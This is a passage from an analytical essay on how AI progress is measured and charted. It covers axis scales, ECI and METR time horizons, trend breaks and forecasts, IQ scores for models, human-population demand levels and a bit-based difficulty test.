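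The open-ended tasks raise a different problem. A horizon depends on a pass mark, which a person has to set for these tasks because a program can't. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier experiments, METR found that AI models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A stricter pass mark would shorten the models' horizons, and it would also change the ratios between them unless it shortened them all by the same factor.

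## Axis choice and the shape of trend lines

People usually judge the pace of AI progress from a chart of scores over time. Whether the line looks straight, steepening or flattening depends on the scale of the score as well as on the models. Suppose the best model's success rate on a fixed test rises from 4.7% to 95.3% over four years.

| Year | Success rate | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Error rate divided by | Gain in log-odds |
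|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 18.2% | 13.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 31.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 31.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 13.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of points, progress speeds up and then slows down. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, progress slows from the start. If the logarithmic axis shows the error rate instead of the score, progress speeds up every year. On a log-odds axis, the rate of progress is constant. Each description is true of the quantity on its axis, but a claim that capability slowed down needs a reason to prefer one axis to the others.

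Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in equal periods of time, so it needs a ratio scale. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at each step. Adding 100 to each value, which an interval scale allows, gives 101, 102, 104, 108, which no longer doubles at each step. A yearly percentage growth rate is therefore not meaningful for an interval-scale index such as the ECI.

### The ECI and time horizons

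Two well-known charts of AI progress have different shapes. The ECI, which combines many benchmarks, has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizons, in minutes of human work, have risen exponentially. Ho and colleagues found a formula that connects them. They took models with both kinds of score, fitted the formula to a random 60% of them and used the rest to check it:

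horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on the paper's scale. The horizon doubles whenever C rises by 0.19, which is about 4.5 points on the published index and close to the 5 points Epoch gave when it launched the ECI.

| Model | Capability (C) | Horizon from the formula | Gain in C | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | – | – |
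| o1 (December 2024) | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 0.68 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 0.37 | 135 |

The gain from o1 to GPT-5 is about half as large as the earlier gain in units of C, but about three times as large in minutes. If C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models, the horizon multiplies by 7.6 each year, doubling about every four months. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line in C and an exponential curve in minutes.

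This is partly because METR's curve relates the log-odds of success to the logarithm of the horizon, so the natural counterpart of C is that logarithm and not the horizon itself. The match was still not guaranteed, because people timed METR's tasks without reference to the ECI. The formula had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for a similar formula based only on GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 across 18 single benchmarks. Its errors for individual models can still be large. If the models' horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the formula's typical error is about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2.

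In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus used the contrast between the charts to argue against alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which looked dramatic on METR's chart but was close to the trend on the ECI. The axis can explain only part of the contrast. On a linear axis of minutes, even a model exactly on an exponential trend appears far above its predecessors. But a model above the trend curve stays above it on every axis, if the curve is redrawn along with the points. If Mythos was well above one trend and close to the other, the cause must be the tasks, measurement error or how people fitted the trends. Marcus's explanation was that the techniques behind Mythos probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

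### Order, dates and lags

Any increasing transformation of the score changes the number assigned to each level, but not the order of the models or the date on which a model first reached a given level. Leads and lags in months therefore stay the same too.

The table compares open-weight models with the leading models of any kind in this way. The scores and dates come from Epoch AI, and the lag is the time since some model first scored at least as high.

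| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First model at that level | Lag | Points behind the leader at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months | 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.2 |

Between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, the gap in ECI points grew by almost a quarter while the lag in months shrank by a third. Both comparisons are meaningful if the ECI is an interval scale, but only the comparison of lags is meaningful if the ECI just ranks models.

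Lags have errors too. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Leading models reached the low end 7.1 months before Kimi K3's release and the high end 2.8 months before. A lag also depends on when companies release their models, and a different set of benchmarks could change the models' order.

### Curvature and sharp breaks

Whether a line curves upwards or downwards does not survive a change of scale. If y is the old score and g(y) the new one, then

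rate of change of g(y) = g′(y) × rate of change of y

where g′(y) is the slope of the conversion curve at y. Suppose y rises steadily. The new score then speeds up wherever the conversion curve gets steeper and slows down wherever it gets flatter, so a suitable g can produce either pattern.

A sharp break, by contrast, keeps the same ratio of slopes under any smooth transformation g with a positive slope at that point. Suppose a trend suddenly becomes twice as steep on a certain date. The score y is the same just before and just after the break, so g′(y) cancels when we divide the later slope by the earlier one, and the ratio on the new scale is still 2.

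The ratio survives only at the break itself. Suppose C rises by 0.352 a year up to a break at C = 1.75, and by 0.689 a year afterwards. In units of C the ratio is 1.96, however long a period one looks at. The formula for horizons converts the same trend into minutes:

| Time on each side of the break | Minutes gained before | Minutes gained after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.8 | 76.5 | 16 |
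| One month | 0.67 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| One week | 0.16 | 0.33 | 2.0 |

Real charts show only a few leading models a year, so analysts can't measure the slope just before a break. Instead, they fit straight lines to a year or more of data on each side, which assumes the trend would have been straight on the chosen scale if nothing had changed. With so few points, it can also be hard to tell a sharp break on one scale from a gentle curve that would be straight on another.

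### The 2024 acceleration

The slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 come from Ho and colleagues, who fitted two connected straight lines to the capabilities of leading models. They estimated the meeting point as part of the fit and got April 2024. The ratio of the unrounded slopes was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for calling a change an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. When the simulated progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months under realistic conditions. But when progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. At the average rate, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result should raise someone's confidence in one from 50% to only 72%. They recommend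 treating such results as a reason to investigate further.

Using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI later estimated that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a 90% acceleration, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It found that METR's horizons also accelerated, but by 40% and in October 2024. If the logarithm of the horizon were exactly a linear function of the ECI, both trends would accelerate on the same date and by the same percentage.

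In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader check on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, measured how well each curve predicted the following months, then added one more result and repeated this. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

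Epoch suggests WeirdML V2 may differ because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained models for. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the check could have missed a change.

### A bend in the axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, offers a rival explanation: the scale of the axis may not be constant. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models, so the new mix of tests could itself make the index rise faster.

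Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. METR's collection also combines different groups of tasks. About a quarter are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer. Success on the longer tasks can rise steeply for the same reason that exact-match scores do on answers with many steps. Lewis argues that the trend in METR's horizons steepens near the point where models finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. This would explain why WeirdML V2, which is a single test, shows no acceleration.

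The rule about sharp breaks excludes this kind of bend because the conversion curve is not smooth there. For example, if the join stretched every later gain by a factor of 1.5, a real 1.3-fold acceleration would look like a 1.95-fold one.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the statistical model would account for their steeper slopes and still estimate capability correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. Lewis considered refitting the ECI on only the earlier or only the later benchmarks but did not, because with so little data, noise could hide a real acceleration.

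Another way to separate the explanations is to compare groups of models that reached the same score at different times. If the axis causes the apparent speed-up, every group should seem to speed up when it passes that score. If a new training method causes it, the groups that adopt the method should speed up when they adopt it, whatever their score.

Epoch's published scores allow a rough version of this test. The leading score in April 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6. Open-weight models passed that level in July 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 129.0. In the year before, open-weight models had gained about 15 points if measured from Llama 2-70B, or 12 if measured from Stable Beluga 2, a stronger model released two days later. In the two years after, up to Kimi K3, they gained 14 points a year. If the axis had stretched by a factor of nearly two at that level, their rate should have almost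 doubled, unless their real progress slowed at the same time. The rate didn't come close to doubling, which is weak evidence against a large bend in the ECI. It is weak because Llama 2-70B's 90% interval is more than 11 points wide.

The same scores also give reason to doubt that reasoning models fully explain the break. It came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Models without reasoning gained 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then 10.0 points in less than 11 months from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. Even if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, these models would have gained only 6.4 points a year before the break, compared with 11.3 after it.

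Running the newer benchmarks on models from 2022 and 2023 that are still available would give better evidence. Every model would then have scores on the same tests, so results from old and new benchmarks would not have to be joined.

### Extending the curves

Curves that agree about the past can disagree enormously about the future. Suppose a leading model's time horizon was about 15 minutes two years ago, 2 hours one year ago and 16 hours today. Three curves fit this history, with t in years from today and h in hours:

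- Exponential: log₂ h = 4 + 3t
- Faster than exponential: log₂ h = 4.1 + 3.6t + 0.3t²
- S-shaped, with a ceiling of 100 hours: h = 100/(1 + 5.25 × 9.33^(−t))

| Time | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
| One year ago | 2 hours | 1.7 hours | 2 hours |
| Today | 16 hours | 17 hours | 16 hours |
| In one year | 128 hours | 256 hours | 64 hours |
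| In two years | 1,024 hours | 5,800 hours | 94 hours |

The curves differ by at most about 25% in the past, much less than the error in most measured horizons. Two years from now, however, they predict tasks of about two working weeks, half a year and almost three years.

Choosing a curve amounts to choosing an axis on which to draw a straight line. The exponential curve is straight on a logarithmic axis, and the S-shaped curve is straight on an axis showing the log-odds of h as a share of the ceiling. Past results can't reveal a ceiling far above anything models have reached.

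Epoch had the same difficulty when it compared eight curves. On each of the three measures that accelerated, several curves that grow faster than a straight line predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate of growth. One of the eight curves was hyperbolic, meaning it reaches infinity on a definite date.

Even a straight-line forecast is sensitive to small choices. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in C to October 2028 and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks. Their formula gives that figure only if a week has 168 hours. METR's human times are hours of work, so the forecast corresponds to about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. The 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, more than an elevenfold range, because the annual gain in C could plausibly be from 0.45 to 0.67.

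The forecast also depends on which years the data cover. When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, the estimated annual gain fell from 0.55 to 0.42, and the predicted capability in October 2028 fell from about 4.5 to 3.8. This change looks modest on a chart of C, but under the formula for horizons it reduces the forecast from about 70 working weeks to 5.

### Forecasts and data on real work

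In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compared extensions of this kind with internal data from two AI companies on how often AI had succeeded at the companies' own work. He used the rule that five ECI points double the horizon at an 80% success rate to estimate the length of task that current models should be able to complete.

| Company | Real tasks at 80% success | Estimate from the ECI ÷ real length | Implied estimate |
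|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 | 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | 6 hours |

The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Naam also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (2026) cited Naam's chart in reply to a critic who extended the METR and ECI trends to argue that transformative AI was close.

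The comparison is strong evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. An error in converting from ECI points is unlikely to explain much of the gap. For a model 17 points above GPT-5, using 4.5 points per doubling instead of 5 changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.3.

Differences between the tasks can explain more. Naam notes that experts in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. That would leave factors of about 3 and 4 to explain. Gaps of 33 and 41 times are also within the range of METR's own results, which include much shorter horizons for visual computer use. METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

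The task lengths on a chart also depend on the success rate it uses. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed almost half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, so a chart at 50% success would show hours rather than the minutes on Naam's chart.

His more important claim is that the gap is growing. If real horizons were always 33 times shorter than the estimates, the two trends would grow at the same rate and form parallel lines on a logarithmic axis. With a doubling time of four months, real horizons would reach any given length about 20 months later than forecast. But according to Naam, OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In that case the delay gets longer every month, and multiplying the forecast by a constant won't correct it. Four months is a short period, though, and changes in the mix of tasks researchers gave to AI could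 also have affected the result.

Ho and colleagues built the method behind the ECI without assuming anything about how capability changes over time, so Naam is not quite right that the index is designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities. The exponential growth appears when someone converts the index into minutes.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* points towards faster progress. It appeared on 5 November, according to Globaia, and uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Zvi adds that the public models alone could suggest a single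 jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Naam cites the same report, but also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Both findings could be correct. An index of benchmark results can rise twice as fast while success on ordinary research tasks improves slowly, because the two scores measure different work. The companies would need to publish success rates for the same models on both kinds of task, month by month and at more than one success level, to show how the two scores are related.

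## "Twice as capable" and IQ scores for AI

People often call a new AI model twice as capable as an old one, or give it an IQ. Checking the first kind of claim requires knowing what doubled. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, while the best models score 85–88%. At 85%, a model gets 1.2 times as many questions right as the experts, makes half as many errors and has 2.4 times their odds of success. Someone can therefore make the model's lead look larger or smaller by choosing which of these measures to cite.

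The same question applies to the other claims in the table, which date from 2025 and 2026. Romero and colleagues cite the figure for research agents, which comes from a 2025 test of AI systems that search the web. The claim about cost comes from 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), a Chinese news article about a developer who built five customer-service apps with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Claim | Quantity compared | Is the ratio meaningful for that quantity? | And for capability? |
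|---|---|---|---|
| The best research agents reach 50–70% of human performance | Test scores | Yes, on that test | No, because zero on the test need not mean zero ability |
| A model with a 400-point Elo lead is ten times as strong | Winning odds | Yes, if the rating model fits | Only for the ability to win votes |
| GPT-5's time horizon is 61 times GPT-4's | Minutes of human work | Yes | Only if capability is proportional to minutes |
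| GPT-5 is 19% above GPT-4 on the ECI | Index points | No, because the zero is arbitrary | No |
| Capabilities advanced twice as fast after October 2025 | Index points per year | Yes, if the index is an interval scale | Only if equal index gains are equal gains in capability |
| AI finishes tasks several times faster than people | Speed | Yes | No, because both finish the same tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol builds apps for a fraction of what Claude Fable 5 costs | Price | Yes | No, because a discount would change the ratio |

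Speed and price are the clearest cases where a ratio can be correct without describing capability. If a developer halves a model's price, customers get twice as many attempts for their money, but the model's abilities don't change.

A percentage of general intelligence, as in "halfway to human level", needs a defined 100% as well as a zero. Suppose a scheme lists ten abilities and gives up to 10 points for each. A model with full marks for five abilities and none for the rest scores 50%, and so does a model with half marks for all ten. The first model can replace a person in half of the listed abilities, but the second may not be good enough to replace one in any. The percentage is also a weighted average, like LiveBench's, so the ratio between two models' scores depends on the weights.

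### What an IQ measures

The first IQs were ratios. Psychologists divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 150. A modern IQ is a rank. Testers give the test to a reference group, find what share of the group a person outscored, and look up the point on a normal curve with the same share below it. If that point is z standard deviations above the mean, then

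IQ = 100 + 15z

Someone who outscores 84% of the reference group is one standard deviation above the mean and has an IQ of 115.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people above | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 16% | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 0.003% | 1 in 31,600 |

An IQ of 140 does not indicate twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70, because the scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If the same test results were scaled to a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of 2.6.

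The steps between IQs are equal only because testers define them that way, by mapping people's ranks to a normal curve. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 takes a person past about 2%. The higher step is much larger in terms of rarity, which it multiplies by 17, while the lower step multiplies it by 3. Mapping the ranks to another curve would change the sizes of the steps but not the ranks.

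### IQ tests for AI models

The best-known source of AI IQ scores is the website Tracking AI. It uses two tests, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). One is a public test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The other is unpublished, which makes its questions less likely to appear in training data. The public test has 35 visual puzzles, according to the Croatian magazine Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). Models that can process images see the originals, and the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, the site may ask up to ten times, and it scores the latest answer.

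News outlets have used these results to compare models with people. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* calls GPT-5.4 Pro's score "higher than 99.96% of all human beings". In July 2026, ETtoday reported that versions of GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished test, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 130, and were the first models to pass 130 on it. ETtoday concluded that GPT-5.6 was smarter than 99% of people.

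These percentages are correct for a normal curve, where 0.04% of people score above 150 and 0.8% above 136. But a share as small as 0.04% is hard to observe. A reference group of 1,000 people would contain, on average, fewer than one who scores above 150, so the figure relies on the assumed shape of the curve. Even an exact rank would describe performance on only one set of puzzles.

A score on one set of puzzles is much more informative about a person than about an AI model, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. AI models can score very differently even on two versions of the same puzzles. The Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* gives these scores from April 2026.

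| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

If the ratio between the two scores in the last row were meaningful, GPT-5.4 Pro would be twice as intelligent on one version of the test as on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 outscored 98% of people when it was given the puzzles in words and 12% when it was given them as images. The comparison with people is also doubtful for every score in the "words" column, because human test-takers solved the puzzles by looking at them. A written description already does part of the task, such as picking out the shapes, and may leave out something a person would notice.

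Exposure to a test in training can also raise a model's score. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test but 64 on the unpublished one. That gap would be expected if the model had seen the public puzzles or discussions of them, although the unpublished test may just be harder for AI. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction, with 130 on the unpublished test and 73 on the public one, for a model it calls GPT-5.5 Pro, though elsewhere it gives the 73 to GPT-5.4 Pro. Memorised answers can't explain a gap in that direction, but a fault in how the public test was run might.

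Small differences near the top mean little. The highest score in the table, 145, and the lowest, 73, differ by at most 35 right answers, so each answer adds at least two points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 141, may have solved one or two fewer puzzles than the leaders, at 145.

Bug defends the ranking as a simple and familiar way to compare models' reasoning over time, as long as readers don't take it as a final measure of intelligence. ETtoday similarly cautions that the tests mainly reflect abstract reasoning and pattern recognition, not factual accuracy, tool use or long-term planning. Giving every new model the same unpublished puzzles is a reasonable way to track progress on those puzzles. But the number solved would show this progress as well as an IQ score does, without suggesting that the model has the other abilities of a person with that IQ.

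Converting the results to IQs also encourages forecasts. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš (2025) found a steep rise in models' scores on both tests and projected it into the future. According to Bug, the best public score rose from 135 to 145 between 2025 and 2026. At that pace, it would pass 200 in less than six years. An IQ of 200 corresponds to about 1 person in 77 billion. That is more than nine times the number of people alive, so no reference group is large enough for a model to hold that rank.

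### Demand levels on fixed scales

An IQ score depends on who else took the test, and an item response score depends on which models and questions were used to fit the scale. Some researchers hope to avoid both problems and obtain a ratio scale by measuring what each task demands. The most prominent attempt is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint published in *Nature* in 2026.

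It uses 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, including the volume of a task. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder than one addition, but don't require better arithmetic. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three examples per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

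In the preprint, a language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and 15 AI models answered the questions. For each ability, plotting a model's success rate against the demand level gives a curve, and together the curves give the model's ability profile on the same scales as the tasks. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. An average score doesn't provide this kind of explanation. For example, DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on AIME doesn't show which of two AIME questions it is more likely to solve.

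The profiles showed that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. The demand levels also predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the text alone, especially for new kinds of task. *ADeLe*, an account by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, presents predicting and explaining results as the work's main benefit.

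However, good predictions don't establish a ratio scale, which also needs a rule that fixes the sizes of the steps. If we relabelled levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, a flexible prediction method would predict just as well, but the old level 4 would now be four times the old level 2 instead of twice. Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the General Scales, state that the rubrics have an absolute zero and that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success.

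This rule can't hold literally over the whole range. Suppose a model has log-odds of 4 at level 1 (a 98% success rate). Its log-odds would be 2 at level 2 (88%) and 1 at level 4 (73%). The log-odds would stay above zero however many times the demand doubled, so the model would always succeed more than half the time, but real models fail most of the hardest tasks.

### Levels based on the human population

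Romero and colleagues propose a different rule, based on how many people could do a task:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is a base. If B is 10, for example, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. Changing the base multiplies every level by the same constant, so L is a ratio scale of rarity. "Twice the level" has a concrete meaning, because passing a level-2 task is as rare as passing two unrelated level-1 tasks.

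The ratios between levels change if the scale's zero moves. According to Romero and colleagues, the original General Scales used a rule of thumb, log_B(√B/p), that adds half a level to every task. The tasks that one in ten and one in a hundred people can do would then be at levels 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 2, and the ratio between them would be 1.67 instead of 2.

The rarity of a skill can also be a poor guide to the ability it requires. Perhaps one person in 10,000 can read a Basque newspaper, which puts the task at about level 4, but ordinary children in the Basque Country learn to do it. If more people elsewhere learned Basque, the task's level would fall, and so would the level of an AI model that reads Basque, even if the model stayed the same.

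Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate p. They took questions from international school tests and other public sources. They gave a language model each question, along with a description of the people who had answered it and those people's success rate. The model then estimated the success rate for the world's population.

To check the method, they asked the language models to estimate rates that were already known, such as the rate for all test-takers given the rate for one subgroup. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates' correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to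 0.7, lower than the 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The models' adjustments improved the estimates on one test and apparently worsened them on the other, and estimating a rate for the whole world requires more extrapolation than either test did.

Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated rarity of success on each question with the question's level on the General Scales. If success became ten times as rare with each additional level, the base would be 10 for every ability.

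| Scale | Estimated base | How much rarer three levels make success |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 4,900 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 times |
| Comprehension | About 1 | Hardly at all |

A model at level 4 for both attention and knowledge is therefore at different points in the human range for each. Higher-level questions on understanding other minds even came out slightly easier for people, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having few examples. They recommend recalibrating the scales before comparing abilities. They also acknowledge that they used few data sources and that the language models have Western biases.

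The top of the scale matters most for judging whether a model is above the human range, but it is also the hardest part to check. With a base of 10, only one person in 100,000 could solve a level-5 task, so a study would need to test 100,000 people to expect one success.

### Difficulty measured in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) introduces the C-test, whose difficulty levels don't depend on human results. Each question shows a sequence and asks for the next five terms. For example, a sequence might begin with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, which are the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

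A small language model, called the reference machine, sets the difficulty. Other software searches for the cheapest hint that lets this machine continue the sequence correctly. The cost of a hint has two parts:

difficulty in bits = −log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(number of tokens used)

The reference machine assigns this probability to the words of the hint after reading the sequence. If the probability is 1 in 1,024, the hint contributes 10 bits. If the machine then takes 256 tokens to reach the answer, that adds 8 bits, for a total of 18. If the machine can continue the sequence without a hint, only the bits for the tokens count. The total is a version of Levin complexity, which bounds how long a systematic search for the rule would take. Each extra bit doubles that bound.

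Software generated 151 questions, and 107 passed a check that their rules gave consistent answers. Hernández-Orallo then removed questions that had a plausible rival answer or that the reference machine couldn't continue even with a hint, which left 51 for the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B. Twelve AI models took the test three times. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%, and for the ten models that also had an ECI score, ability had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI.

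Hernández-Orallo describes these abilities as lying on a ratio scale and tests this by changing the reference machine. If the scale has a true zero, a new machine should only multiply every ability by the same constant, as a change of unit does. If the zero is arbitrary, the new machine may also add a constant.

Abilities under the three machines had correlations of at least 0.985. The best-fitting lines between them had added constants of 7, 1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero. Compared with abilities under Qwen3-14B, those under the smaller Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as large, and those under Phi-4-reasoning were about the same.

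The published curves show how this affects a claim of "twice as capable". They give the difficulties at which each model's success rate falls to two-thirds and one-third. On a logistic curve, the 50% point is halfway between those two difficulties.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 239 bits | 152 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 bits | 121 bits | 78 bits |
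| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 bits | 125 bits | 98 bits |
| Sol ÷ Haiku | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Sol ÷ Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has about twice Claude Haiku 4.5's ability under all three machines. Few other AI scores support a ratio that stays this stable when the instrument changes. Sol's ratio to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite varies more, and which of the two weaker models is better depends on the machine.

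Hernández-Orallo calls the result "just an empirical check" and notes that the study did not set out to answer this question. The evidence for a true zero is weaker than the correlations suggest. Abilities under Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning are about equal and would stay equal if one added 100 bits to both, so only the comparisons with Qwen3-8B can show where zero is. But the hardest question that Qwen3-8B could rate was 190 bits, and the six strongest models have abilities above that, up to 239 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from extending the fitted curves beyond the data. The fits also included artificial results that set every model's success at 100% for a difficulty of zero, which helps to tie all the curves to the same starting point.

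The zero also depends on the choice of unit. The formula measures time in tokens, but it could use arithmetic operations instead. Qwen3-14B performs roughly 30 billion operations per token, so this change would add about 35 bits to every difficulty. If the abilities rose by the same amount, GPT-5.6 Sol's would be 1.6 times Haiku's instead of 1.8 times.

Even if the zero were settled, we would still have to choose between comparing bits and comparing the search effort they represent. Under Qwen3-14B, GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 73 bits above Haiku's, which corresponds to a search more than 10²¹ times as long, but nobody would conclude that Sol is 10²¹ times as capable. The ratio of bits is more plausible and varies much less between reference machines than the ratio of search efforts, but it is a ratio of logarithms, like a ratio of doublings in time horizons.

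The test is also limited to sequences in English, mostly from Western culture. It counts refusals as failures, and about two-fifths of the replies attributed to Claude Fable 5.1 came from other models, because Anthropic's system forwarded them the requests that Fable had refused. A much simpler measure predicted success nearly as well as the difficulty in bits, with a correlation of −0.70. This measure is the length in characters of whichever full description of the rule takes the fewest bits.

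Hernández-Orallo suggests checking next whether ability in bits adds up with the logarithm of the computing power used in training and in answering. A sharper test of the zero point would use reference machines whose abilities differ by a large factor, and give each machine enough questions that even the strongest models would mostly fail.
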